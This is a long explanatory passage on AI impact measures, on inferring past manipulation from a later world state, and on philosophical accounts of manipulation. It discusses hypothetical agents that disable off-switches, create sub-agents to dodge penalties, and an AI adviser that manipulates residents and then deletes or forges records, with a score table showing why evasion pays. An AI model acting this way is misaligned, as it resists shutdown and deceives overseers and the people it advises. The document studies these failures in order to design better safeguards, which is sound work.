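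In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The initial-inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The vase would have broken in that case, so the agent keeps losing points while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Naiff and Goel don't think offsetting is always bad, since a robot that opens a door on its way out to buy groceries should close it again. They worry more about an agent reversing changes it made long ago, after people have come to rely on them.

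The initial-inaction baseline could have stranger results in a larger world. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if the AI had done nothing.

Future inaction avoids both problems but depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If a self-driving car is on a winding road and the agent does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

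### Relative reachability

The agent also needs a way of measuring distance from the baseline. An obvious choice is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, but if that is impossible the penalty is already at its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead ask how many other states the agent has put out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

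reach(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the journey takes, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has 0. *Relative reachability* is then the average loss compared with the baseline:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(reach(s′_t; s) − reach(s_t; s), 0)

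where |S| is the number of possible states. A third gridworld, in which a box blocks the agent's path, shows why this helps. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it can't restore the starting state exactly, but pushing it into a corner rules out many more states than pushing it to the side.

Krakovna and colleagues scaled performance so that 1 was the best possible score and 0 meant the undesirable behaviour. On the box test, the simple penalty for unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability scored close to 1. Relative reachability scored 0 on the sushi test with the initial-state baseline, because the agent took the sushi. It also scored 0 on the vase test with the initial-inaction baseline and discounting, because the agent put the vase back. With stepwise inaction, relative reachability did well on all three tests. But an agent with no penalty scored 0.8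 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so those two tests mainly show that a badly chosen penalty can make an agent cause harm it would rarely cause without one.

### Impact as a change in what agents can achieve

Alexander Turner argued in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that impact is any change in the ability to achieve goals, and that researchers had been wrong to look for it in particle positions or lists of variables. His definition generalizes the idea of an event being bad for someone, which he suggested means that it reduces their ability to achieve their goals. Making one paperclip leaves an agent able to do nearly everything it could do before, but turning the planet into paperclips does not. An agent that greatly improves its own algorithms also has a large impact, even if nothing visible has changed yet, because it could now achieve far more.

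Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this into a penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

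Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The absolute value means that gains in ability count as well as losses. Suppose that an agent expects someone to switch it off. By disabling the switch it would keep abilities it was about to lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

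Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five gridworlds, with thirty auxiliary reward functions generated at random:

| Agent | Crate stuck in corner | Person bumped | Off-switch disabled | Vase put back on belt | Pallet stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | avoided | avoided | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| Initial-state baseline | avoided | avoided | failed | avoided | failed |
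| Initial-inaction baseline | avoided | avoided | avoided | failed | avoided |
| Penalty on losses only | avoided | avoided | failed | avoided | avoided |
| Relative reachability | avoided | avoided | failed | failed | avoided |
| No penalty | failed | failed | failed | avoided | avoided |

In this comparison, relative reachability used the initial-inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their own baseline and their own rule for which changes to count, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about the two measures. In the version of their method that learned without a model of its environment, as few as five random reward functions were enough. They took this as a sign that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman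 and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from weaker overseers.

Turner's definition treats the two harmful plans for the water mains differently. The sealant has a large impact if the AI looks far enough ahead, because poisoned groundwater interferes with many goals. The shut-off may hardly count, because the AI controls the valves and could reconnect the district at any time. It therefore keeps nearly all of its own abilities, even though the residents have to carry water home in buckets. Turner's concept would cover what the residents can no longer do, but his formula uses the agent's abilities as a proxy. He explained that humanity's abilities are complicated to work with and that using the agent's produces better behaviour.

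An agent could exploit the same gap by building a second agent. Naiff and Goel report that this can avoid a penalty on gains in the first agent's ability, because the penalty doesn't cover the second agent's actions.

### Delayed effects and future tasks

Comparing at each step doesn't remove the problem of choosing which time to look at. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is one point for every step it stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore only 1, although the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing.

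Their full method solves this with *rollouts*. The agent simulates acting once and then doing nothing, simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares the results several steps later (up to step nine in the experiments). But this again relies on a single later date, and Krakovna and colleagues objected that it misses any effect after that date. They instead used a weighted average over all later steps, with weights that shrink at a rate set by the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, about 37% of the weight lies beyond the hundredth step but only 0.004% beyond the thousandth, so a disaster in the distant future still counts for almost nothing.

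*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates another weakness of stepwise comparison with an agent that has to go to the shop. The agent opens the front door, and unless it closes the door again, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout penalises the agent for opening the door, since the vase would break if it then did nothing. But the agent has to open the door to leave, and once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase. The agent therefore receives the same penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards, and has no reason to close it. Under the initial-inaction baseline the vase is still intact, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

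The 2020 paper therefore returns to the initial-inaction baseline and rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. If the agent needs n_i steps to complete future task i from its present state, and would need n′_i from the baseline state, then in a predictable environment that task contributes

γ^max(n_i, n′_i)

to its reward. A task that needs the vase contributes nothing once the vase is broken. A task that needs the sushi contributes nothing whatever the agent does, because in the baseline the customer has eaten it, so there is no reason to take it away.

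An agent that calculated this method exactly caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. Without the baseline, it interfered with the sushi once per episode. When a neural network approximated the calculation, adding the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. This agent still caused 1.04 side effects per episode in the largest puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent with no such reward. The exact method ran out of memory on that puzzle, which has only three boxes and three coins. None of the tests checked for offsetting, the known weakness of this baseline.

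### Restricting one's own choices

Armstrong later found that measures such as attainable utility preservation can also give an agent a reason to limit its own future choices. The penalty depends on the alternatives the agent had, so the agent may be able to reduce it by changing those alternatives. He demonstrated this in a gridworld.

Suppose a robot has a ten-step job, and each step changes its ability to pursue some other goal by 1 compared with standing still. The penalties for the job add up to 10. If the robot first permanently gives up the other goal, for a single penalty of 3, its ability to pursue that goal is zero whether it moves or stands still. The ten steps then add no penalty, so the robot can reduce its total penalty for the same job from 10 to 3.

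This kind of inconsistency doesn't arise if the agent's options stay fixed and its reward depends only on its current state and action. It appears when something outside the model can restrict those options and still affect the penalty. The designers could add a variable to the model that records whether the agent has limited itself. The agent's preferences would then be consistent over time, but its reward would depend on that variable, and it could still gain by giving up options its designers wanted it to keep.

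## Can the world at a later time show that someone was manipulated earlier?

The reservoir example assumed that a year of honest advice and a year of manipulation ended in the same state. In a real town, whether an inspector could always detect the manipulation depends on how much evidence of the past survives in a form the inspector can read, and on what the adviser does to that evidence. Philosophers also disagree about whether having been manipulated is a fact about a person's present state or about how the person came to be in it, and better evidence would not settle that dispute.

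### Many pasts, one description

An inspector at the fixed time T scores the town from a description of it, so two histories that end in the same description get the same score. Armstrong had already noted in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* that worlds with different pasts can have the same future.

We can roughly estimate how many different histories share the same description by counting. Suppose the adviser talks to 400 residents and either manipulates each one or doesn't, which gives 2^400 possible patterns. A description with twenty yes-or-no variables can take only about a million values, so each value covers 2^380 patterns on average. The council may only want to know how many residents the adviser manipulated, and nine yes-or-no variables are enough to represent any number up to 400. But something in the town still has to preserve that number until T.

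The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel discuss the general problem of inferring the past from a later state in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013). They start from Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows every force and the position of every object and so can calculate the past as easily as the future. They point out that recovering the past fully takes more than deterministic laws, because the relation between earlier and later states must also be one-to-one. If two earlier states lead to the same later one, even perfect knowledge of the later state doesn't show which came before.

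The state of the world at a later time may hold information about the past that ordinary measurements miss. Suppose one room starts at 15 degrees and another at 25, and an hour later both thermometers read 20. The air molecules in the two rooms are still moving differently, and in principle those movements could reflect each room's starting temperature.

### Running the laws backwards

In Newtonian mechanics, the position and momentum of every particle at one moment determine the whole past as well as the whole future, so two different pasts can't lead to the same complete microstate. If the town obeyed such laws, the honest year and the manipulative year would leave different arrangements of molecules at T, even if every file and every opinion matched.

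This has an odd consequence for end-state scoring. If the complete end state fixes the history, there is some function g with h = g(s_T). Any score on histories can then be rewritten as

U(h) = U(g(s_T))

which depends only on the end state. A designer could deduct points for every deceived resident and truthfully call the result an end-state utility function.

Nobody could use it, as an example from the philosopher Adam Elga shows. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If you reversed the velocity of every particle at 8:05, the egg would uncook, and vibrations in the air and the pan would converge on it and throw it back up into its shell. This takes such exact coordination that if you moved a few molecules in the pan, the egg would sit there cooling instead.

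You calculate the past from the state at 8:05 in the same way. If you shift a few molecules before applying the laws, you get a past in which nobody cracked an egg, and the egg instead formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime and slowly became fresher. Elga expects the same sensitivity to small changes wherever the parts of a system affect each other strongly, as when a glass shatters or milk mixes into coffee.

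A tiny error in measuring the town at T could produce a completely false history. No instrument can distinguish states that differ by a few molecules, so a usable score has to treat them as the same, and the end state then no longer determines what happened earlier. Even with a perfect reconstruction of the year's events, the designers would still have to decide which events were manipulation.

The argument also requires that the laws are deterministic and that the inspector can examine everything. *Irreversibility and the Arrow of Time* (2022) considers physical systems for which this fails, such as a Brownian walker, which is a particle that moves at random. You can't work out where the walker was earlier from where it is now, so you need a record of its position made at the time.

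A partial description loses information about the future too. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) explains that if you know the complete state of a system, learning its earlier states doesn't improve your predictions of what it will do next. If you know only part of the state, the earlier history can still help. A council could use this as a test. Suppose residents in two towns gave the same answers to a survey, but knowing what the adviser told them a year ago still helped to predict how they would vote next time. Then the conversations must have had a lasting effect that the survey missed.

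### What a trace can prove

Most people are more optimistic than this about learning what happened, because events leave so many traces. In Elga's example, Gretta remembers cracking the egg, bits of it stick to the pan, and a neighbour has filmed her. The philosopher David Lewis thought that an event usually leaves many separate sets of traces, and he suggested that any one of these sets, given the laws of nature, could guarantee that the event took place.

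Lewis used this to explain why the future depends on the past and not the reverse. Suppose you could change history so that Gretta never cracked the egg. If you intervened just before 8:00, a few extra neurons firing in her brain might be enough to make her put it back in the refrigerator. If you intervened afterwards and wanted everything from 8:05 onwards to stay as it was, you would apparently have to create her memory, the bits of egg and the neighbour's film without the egg being cracked. Lewis concluded that this would take an enormous miracle. If he was right, an AI that wanted to remove every trace of its manipulation would have a similarly enormous job.

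Elga's egg shows that the traces of an event and the laws of nature together don't guarantee that the event happened. Moving a few molecules at 8:05 gives a world with the same memory, bits of egg and film, but all of them are misleading. A defender of Lewis could reply that slime turning into a fresh egg violates the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder tends to increase, and that this should also count as a miracle. But the defender would then be conceding that the traces prove nothing without a further assumption about how the world behaves.

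In *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020), this assumption is that the universe began in a highly ordered, low-entropy state. Most things that look like records then turn out to be reliable. If we assumed only that every microstate compatible with the present was equally likely, the best explanation of a shoe that seemed to have belonged to Napoleon would be a random fluctuation.

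*Memory and entropy* (2020) shows how that early order produces traces. Separate systems are enough, provided they start at different temperatures and take a long time to even out. This roughly explains why a word spoken to a resident can leave a lasting trace in the resident's memory but not in the air of the room. The sound warms the air too little to measure and fades, whereas a change in memory may last for decades.

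Elga's argument matters to a council because a trace is only as reliable as the inspector's assumptions about where it came from. The council doesn't need to worry that its transcripts formed out of slime, but an AI with access to the files can make the inspector's assumptions false without violating the second law of thermodynamics.

Traces can also exist without anyone being able to interpret them. *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) objects on these grounds to the claim that the abundance of traces Lewis describes puts historical sciences on an equal footing with experimental ones. Many present traces could each be enough to determine what happened, and investigators could still be unable to work it out. That can change as methods improve. Dinosaur colours seemed lost for good until palaeontologists learned to infer them from the fossilised remains of the structures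 that hold pigment. A council that expects better methods therefore has some reason to keep material it can't yet interpret.

### How evidence fades

Sober and Steel use likelihood ratios to measure how much evidence about the past remains in the present. Suppose a system can be in state 0 or state 1. If it started in 0, it is in 0 now with probability 0.96. If it started in 1, it is in 1 now with probability 0.98, and so in 0 with probability 0.02. Finding it in 0 now is therefore 0.96/0.02 = 48 times as likely if it started in 0 as if it started in 1. They mention a convention by which a ratio of 8 separates strong evidence from weak, so a ratio of 48 is very strong evidence.

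If the process repeats with the same probabilities at every step, the ratio falls below 8 at the sixth step, to about 4.5 at the tenth and to about 1.1 at the fiftieth. Sober and Steel describe a general theorem that explains this decline. If the probabilities stay fixed, every state can eventually lead to every other, and a couple of technical conditions hold, then the information the present carries about the past shrinks towards zero as the time between them grows.

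Copying can counteract the loss of information about the past. A hundred living descendants can together carry more information about a remote ancestor than about a more recent one. Similarly, a resident who repeats the adviser's words to her sister creates a second record of them that might survive.

Information can also last indefinitely if a process reaches a state it can't leave. One example is a population in which each individual has trait A or trait B, chance alone decides which trait spreads, and mutation never brings back a lost trait. Everybody having A today is more than 20 times as likely if everybody had A at some earlier time than if only 5% did. This ratio falls towards 20 as the gap in time grows, but never below it.

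Sober and Steel's most useful result for judging an AI concerns pressure towards an outcome. They compare several ways that every member of a population could have come to have trait A. We can learn less about the population's past from A's presence today if natural selection steadily favoured A than if A spread by chance, and much less than if selection worked against it. They connect this with Darwin's remark that useful features tend to conceal ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are good for swimming, so the likeness is weak evidence that they are related.

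An honest adviser and a manipulative one both work towards the outcomes that designers reward, such as a finished reservoir and satisfied residents, so finding these outcomes at T is weak evidence of which adviser the town had. Details that neither adviser was aiming for, such as whether anyone in town has heard of the leaking mains, are likely to be better evidence. Adding those details to the score would make them less useful as evidence, because the adviser would then start aiming for them too.

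### A robot that reads the past from a room

In at least one experimental setting, a program infers a good deal about the past from a single state. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In its example, Alice tells her robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she was probably taking care not to break it.

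Their method searches for the preferences that would best explain the room. It assumes that Alice scores each state by adding up weighted features, such as the number of broken vases. It also assumes that she chooses almost at random between options she values about equally, and nearly always takes the better one when the difference is large. If θ stands for her weights and s_0 for the state the robot finds, then

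p(s_0|θ) = Σ p(τ|θ)

where the sum runs over every history τ that could have ended in s_0. The robot looks for the θ that makes s_0 most probable, taking into account a prior belief about θ, and combines the result with its instructions.

Each time Alice crosses the room without breaking the vase, we have more evidence that she cares about it. Suppose that on each crossing she has a 50% chance of breaking it if she doesn't care and a 1% chance if she does. After one crossing, the vase is about twice as likely to be intact if she cares as if she doesn't. After five, it is about 30 times as likely.

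Shah and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds. Besides the room with the vase, one world had a toy train that broke if the robot stepped on it. Another was an orchard where the robot had no instructions and had to infer from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more. A third had a train that ran on batteries, one of which was already gone. The robot's instructions mentioned keeping the train running in the easy version but not in the hard one. The last world was a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken.

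| Method | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | failed | failed | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| Penalty for changing features | passed | failed | failed | only with a small penalty | failed | passed |
| Relative reachability | passed | passed | failed | only with a small penalty | failed | passed |
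| Inferring Alice's preferences | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | failed |

The penalty for changing features did worst with the toy train, because the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. Neither penalty could solve the hard battery problem, since both treated using up a battery as damage. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences saw a missing battery and a running train, and concluded that using batteries was fine.

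Alice would never have gone near the far-away vase, so finding it intact was no evidence of whether she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The robot made this mistake only when it knew where Alice had started. When it gave every possible starting point equal weight, some of the routes it considered passed the vase, so the robot avoided breaking it.

The robot also had to assume how long Alice had been there. If it assumed too short a time, it learned little. If the assumed time was too long, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated how much she wanted apples, because picking only two in 100 steps would suggest she wasn't very keen on them.

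Even in these tiny worlds, the robot couldn't tell some pasts apart. The room with the vase would have looked the same whether or not Alice liked walking on carpets. In the battery world, wanting the train to run was almost impossible to distinguish from wanting to get rid of batteries.

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. The researchers chose by hand the features that might matter, and the robot knows exactly how its world works. Without that knowledge, the robot would find it hard to tell whether people had produced a given feature at all. A more important assumption for detecting manipulation is that Alice was acting for her own ends and had no reason to mislead the robot that would later inspect the room. In the town where the adviser played on people's fears, a robot using the same reasoning would see a reservoir and unrepaired mains and wrongly infer that the residents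 had wanted it that way.

### Erasing and forging records

Now suppose that, before she searches the archive, the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser manipulated the residents. She then looks for signs of manipulation, for example a private list of what each resident fears. Such a list turns up in 80% of towns with a manipulative adviser and 4% of towns with an honest one, so it is 20 times as likely under manipulation.

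Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. If she searches and finds nothing, the ratio is 0.2/0.96, and her probability falls to about 2.3%, provided she trusts the archive.

A designer might try to use this by deducting the inspector's suspicion from the score. With the earlier chances of 0.7 and 0.95 for getting the reservoir built, the adviser's options look like this:

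| Plan | Chance of reservoir | Average suspicion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, archive left alone | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Honest, archive emptied | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Manipulative, archive left alone | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Manipulative, archive emptied | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

Honesty is clearly the better strategy if the adviser can't alter the archive, but if it can, manipulating someone and then deleting the records is better. Raising the penalty for suspicion doesn't help, because an honest adviser that leaves its files alone occasionally looks guilty by accident, while one that deletes everything never does. Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of measuring impact by how hard the AI is to detect would also reward deletion.

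The inspector can work this out too. If honest and manipulative advisers all empty their archives, an empty archive is equally likely in both cases, so she should return to her original estimate of 10%. The town's privacy rule, which erased the honest adviser's conversations after ninety days, unintentionally has the same effect.

She could insist that advisers keep their records. Suppose honest advisers then lose theirs in only 5% of cases and manipulative ones always delete theirs. A missing archive is then 20 times as likely under manipulation, and finding it missing puts her probability of manipulation at 69% again. A manipulative adviser would therefore do better to forge records than to delete them. If 95% of manipulative advisers can produce a clean set of transcripts, and 99% of honest ones have a clean set anyway, then a clean set lowers her probability only from 10% to about 9.6%.

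Evidence can also be forged to make an honest adviser look manipulative. If a rival AI plants the incriminating list in enough towns that half of those with honest advisers have one, a list is only 1.6 times as likely under manipulation as under honest advice. Finding one then raises the probability of manipulation from 10% to about 15%. This leaves the inspector's best evidence of little use, even in towns where nobody forged anything.

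Sober and Steel explain the data processing inequality, which implies that an edited record can't contain more information about an event than the original did if the edited version depends on the event only through the original. But an AI editing its own records knows what it did, so its edits can depend on that directly. If it deletes files only when it has manipulated somebody, the deletions are new evidence of manipulation. To avoid this, it would have to do the same editing after giving honest advice, or make the results look the same in both cases.

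Independent records make manipulation harder for the adviser to hide. Two pieces of evidence, each 20 times as likely under manipulation, would raise the inspector's probability from 10% to nearly 98%, but only if they are independent of each other. A hundred files on a server that the adviser controls may be worth no more than one. A diary in a resident's kitchen drawer could be worth more than all of them if the adviser doesn't know about it.

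### Adding a log to the state

We could respond by adding a complete log of the adviser's actions to the state at T. This works mathematically, as did adding the single line recording that the adviser hid an option.

In the town, the log also has to be faithful, and there are good ways to protect it from later tampering. For example, a program can add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry and that entry's code. Changing an old entry would then require changing every code after it, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest code elsewhere would notice. This method can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, and it doesn't cover conversations that weren't recorded.

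A complete transcript would still miss part of what the manipulative adviser did. The adviser never mentioned that the town could repair its mains, and a transcript records only what was said. To recognise the omission, a reader would need to know that the adviser knew about the mains, and perhaps why it kept quiet. The log would therefore have to cover what the adviser knew and how it reached its decisions, which are much harder to record faithfully than words on a screen.

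Even if the council manages all this, it still has to decide which log entries count as manipulation. Take the manipulative adviser's 400 conversations, with a reservoir worth 1 point and a penalty of 0.001 points per manipulated resident. If only false statements count, and the adviser made none, then no residents were manipulated and the plan's expected score is 0.95. If concealing a cheaper option and harping on people's fears also count, then 400 residents were manipulated and the score is 0.55. Honest advice scores 0.70, so with the same faithful log, manipulation is the best plan under the first definition but worse than honest advice under the second. Accounts of what makes influence illegitimate differ a good deal, and the council can't use a log to choose between them.

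This gives the council a reason to keep the conversations and not just a count of violations. If it later decides that its definition was too narrow, it can judge the transcripts again, which it can't do with a count. But the town would then have to keep records of what its residents are afraid of, which is what its privacy rule was meant to prevent.

### Is being manipulated a fact about the present?

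So far the past has mattered because it was hard to find out. But suppose an inspector could examine the residents' minds at T in complete detail. Would anything about the manipulated residents at that time make it true that they had been manipulated?

Philosophers have argued about a closely related question, whether people are responsible for what they do when somebody else has tampered with their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* divides the answers into structural and historical ones. On Harry Frankfurt's structural view, responsibility depends on how a person's desires fit together. He imagines two addicts who both want a drug and take it. One is glad to be moved by this desire, while the other wishes he weren't and struggles against it in vain. Only the willing addict acts freely in the sense that interests Frankfurt, because he endorses the desire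 that moves him.

This test depends only on a person's state when it is applied, so a resident who wants the reservoir, and on reflection is happy to want it, passes whichever adviser she had. Gary Watson objected that if ordinary desires may not represent a person, desires about desires may not either, and he proposed comparing people's desires with their values instead. An inspector could still, in principle, make that comparison at T.

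John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected that brainwashing or subliminal advertising could produce the harmony that Frankfurt asks for. They thought we wouldn't hold the victim responsible, because what moved her wasn't really her own. Alfred Mele made the objection more precise by comparing two women. Ann acquired her values in the normal way, while neuroscientists manipulated Beth into having the same values, which she reflectively endorses. Mele thinks that Beth has only "ersatz self-government". If he is right, a score based only on the women's values and their attitudes to those values will miss this difference, however precisely those are measured.

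A structuralist can deny that Ann and Beth differ in responsibility, which Michael McKenna calls taking a hard line. Beth got her values in an odd way, but nobody chooses the upbringing, temperament and accidents that gave them their values, or the source of their ability to revise those values. Beth may therefore be as responsible as Ann.

Derk Pereboom runs the same comparison in the opposite direction. In his first case, neuroscientists use something like radio signals to control the reasoning of a man named Plum, who decides to commit a murder. In the second they programmed him, in the third his culture shaped him, and in the last he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between one case and the next. He concludes that since Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the last, and nobody else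 in such a world is either. One reply is that the neuroscientists undermine Plum's responsibility in some way that ordinary causes don't, but anyone who gives this reply has to explain the difference. The dispute, which Vargas calls the "history issue" in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, remains contentious.

Even if the structuralists are entirely right about responsibility, the objection to end-state scoring stands, because people can be responsible for their actions and still have been wronged. Beth may be fully responsible for everything she does from now on, but the neuroscientists have still wronged her. The residents who voted out of cultivated fear may likewise be fully responsible for their votes, which leaves open whether the adviser treated them badly. Answering the objection would require claiming that nothing bad happened as long as everyone's desires fit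 together afterwards, and Frankfurt's account of the addicts doesn't commit anyone to that claim.

Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction about property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under an end-state principle of justice, whether a distribution of wealth is just depends on its pattern, such as how equal it is. Under a historical principle, it depends on how people came to have what they have. If two towns had identical distributions, one through gifts and fair trade and the other through theft, they would be equally just under an end-state principle. Nozick also saw that using several dates doesn't make a principle historical. A rule that gives people more today because they had less last year still depends only on the distribution at each date, so it wouldn't account for the theft either.

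The comparison with theft seems right to me­asure manipulation by, at least for what the adviser did to the residents.

A stolen bicycle may have scratches that prove the theft, but the scratches don't make it stolen. It would still be stolen if the thief polished them out.

How the residents would react at T if told that the adviser had manipulated them can't show whether it happened. The manipulated residents would presumably be furious. But if the two towns really are in the same state at T, the residents of the honest town would be just as furious on hearing the same story, even though it would be false in their town, because they have the same tempers, the same trust in the council and the same gaps in their memory.

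## What separates legitimate from illegitimate influence on what people want?

To deduct points for manipulation, the town's council has to define it. We all influence what other people want, and most of us welcome some of this influence and resent the rest. Robert Noggle reviews attempts to tell the two kinds apart in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagines that Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. Irving might then exaggerate the advantages of his idea, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, make her doubt her own judgement or play on something she fears. People call all these tactics manipulation, but it isn't obvious what they have in common.

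They are also much milder than what the neuroscientists did to Beth in Mele's example. Tonya keeps nearly all her values, and in some sense she still makes up her own mind.

### Five conversations

Suppose the town's AI adviser has five conversations. In each one, it earns a point if the resident ends up wanting what the adviser is aiming for, and it plans what to say accordingly.

A teacher wants the reservoir until the adviser tells her, truthfully, that the town could repair its leaking mains for less money. A shopkeeper has never worried about drought. The adviser tells him the correct odds of a drought and shows him photographs of dead cattle in a dry riverbed from the last one, and he decides he wants the reservoir. The adviser tells a nurse six true facts in favour of the reservoir and none of the true facts against it.

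A student writes to the adviser late at night. The adviser works out from his messages that he is feeling low and would welcome anything that promised safety, and it chooses that moment to bring up the reservoir. Finally, a farmer who once lost his herd dreads the next drought so much that he can think of little else. He asks the adviser to help him care less about it. The adviser teaches him breathing exercises and has him look at pictures of dry fields until they stop upsetting him.

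Most people would probably accept what the adviser did to the teacher and the farmer, and object to what it did to the student. They might argue about the shopkeeper and the nurse.

### Going around reason

Manipulation is often thought to bypass a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the purest example if it worked as well as people imagine. But Noggle points out that this definition is too narrow, because none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning completely. Likewise, the student thinks about the reservoir before deciding he wants it.

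We could use a broader test and count any influence that works by non-rational means as illegitimate. That would include the adviser's use of the student's mood, but also the shopkeeper's photographs and the farmer's exercises. Noggle gives other examples that few people would condemn, such as gruesome warnings that tell smokers nothing new, or dressing up for a date. A defender could answer that feeling a fitting emotion is a way of responding to reasons, so frightening people about a real danger is fine. But then the defender has to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the original question of which influences are legitimate.

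Other philosophers accept that manipulators use our reasoning, but object that they make it work worse. Massimo Renzo argues that the manipulator deliberately exploits a person's ability to act on reasons so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This explains what is wrong with the nurse's six facts. Choosing them carefully works because she reasons well from them.

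Noggle worries about this approach because there are several kinds of reasons. Suppose the reservoir would raise the value of the nurse's land but flood her neighbour's fields. An adviser that talks only about the neighbour makes the nurse respond better to moral reasons and worse to selfish ones, and the approach doesn't settle whether that is an improvement.

### Tricks and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed treating manipulation as a kind of trickery that can target attention and emotions as well as beliefs. Ideally, beliefs are true, attention goes to what matters for the choice, and emotions suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. The nurse believes nothing false, but she is attending to the wrong thing.

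Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards count. Suppose the adviser sincerely but wrongly believes that nobody can repair the mains, and so doesn't mention them. It has directed the nurse's attention properly by its own standards but misdirected it by an objective one. An inspector would have to find out what the adviser believed to apply its standards, but would only have to know about the mains to apply the objective one.

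Trickery doesn't explain nagging or emotional blackmail, where the victim may understand the situation perfectly. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. They place this kind of pressure between rational persuasion and coercion. Most writers who discuss such pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

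Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we use the same word for both. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Under pressure, the mistake is weakness of will, meaning that the person does what she herself considers the worse choice. This may not fit the patient, who might sensibly decide that a good relationship with his doctor is worth taking a pill.

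On Michael Klenk's account, an influencer manipulates someone by not caring whether the method used reveals any reasons for that person to do what the influencer wants. This account suits AI systems because it doesn't require a wish to mislead. But it also seems to imply that an adviser that says whatever earns the point manipulated the teacher, although everything it told her was true and useful, because it would have lied to her if a lie had worked better.

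### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. They count an influence as covert if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user can't see.

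The attraction is that someone who notices an influence can agree to it or resist it. The student can do neither, because he doesn't know why the subject came up.

Nagging is again the obvious counterexample, since it is hard to miss. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply that an influence you are aware of is persuasion if you agree to it and coercion if you don't. That would make a teenager who nags their parents for a new phone a coercer. But by the definition of coercion the paper cites, a coercer leaves the victim only one acceptable choice, and the parents can still say no.

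It is also hard to specify what has to be hidden for influence to count as covert. Hardly anyone understands how an AI system chooses its words or how its developers trained it, and some people don't even know that one is operating. If ignorance of any of these is enough to make influence covert, nearly everything an AI does qualifies. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

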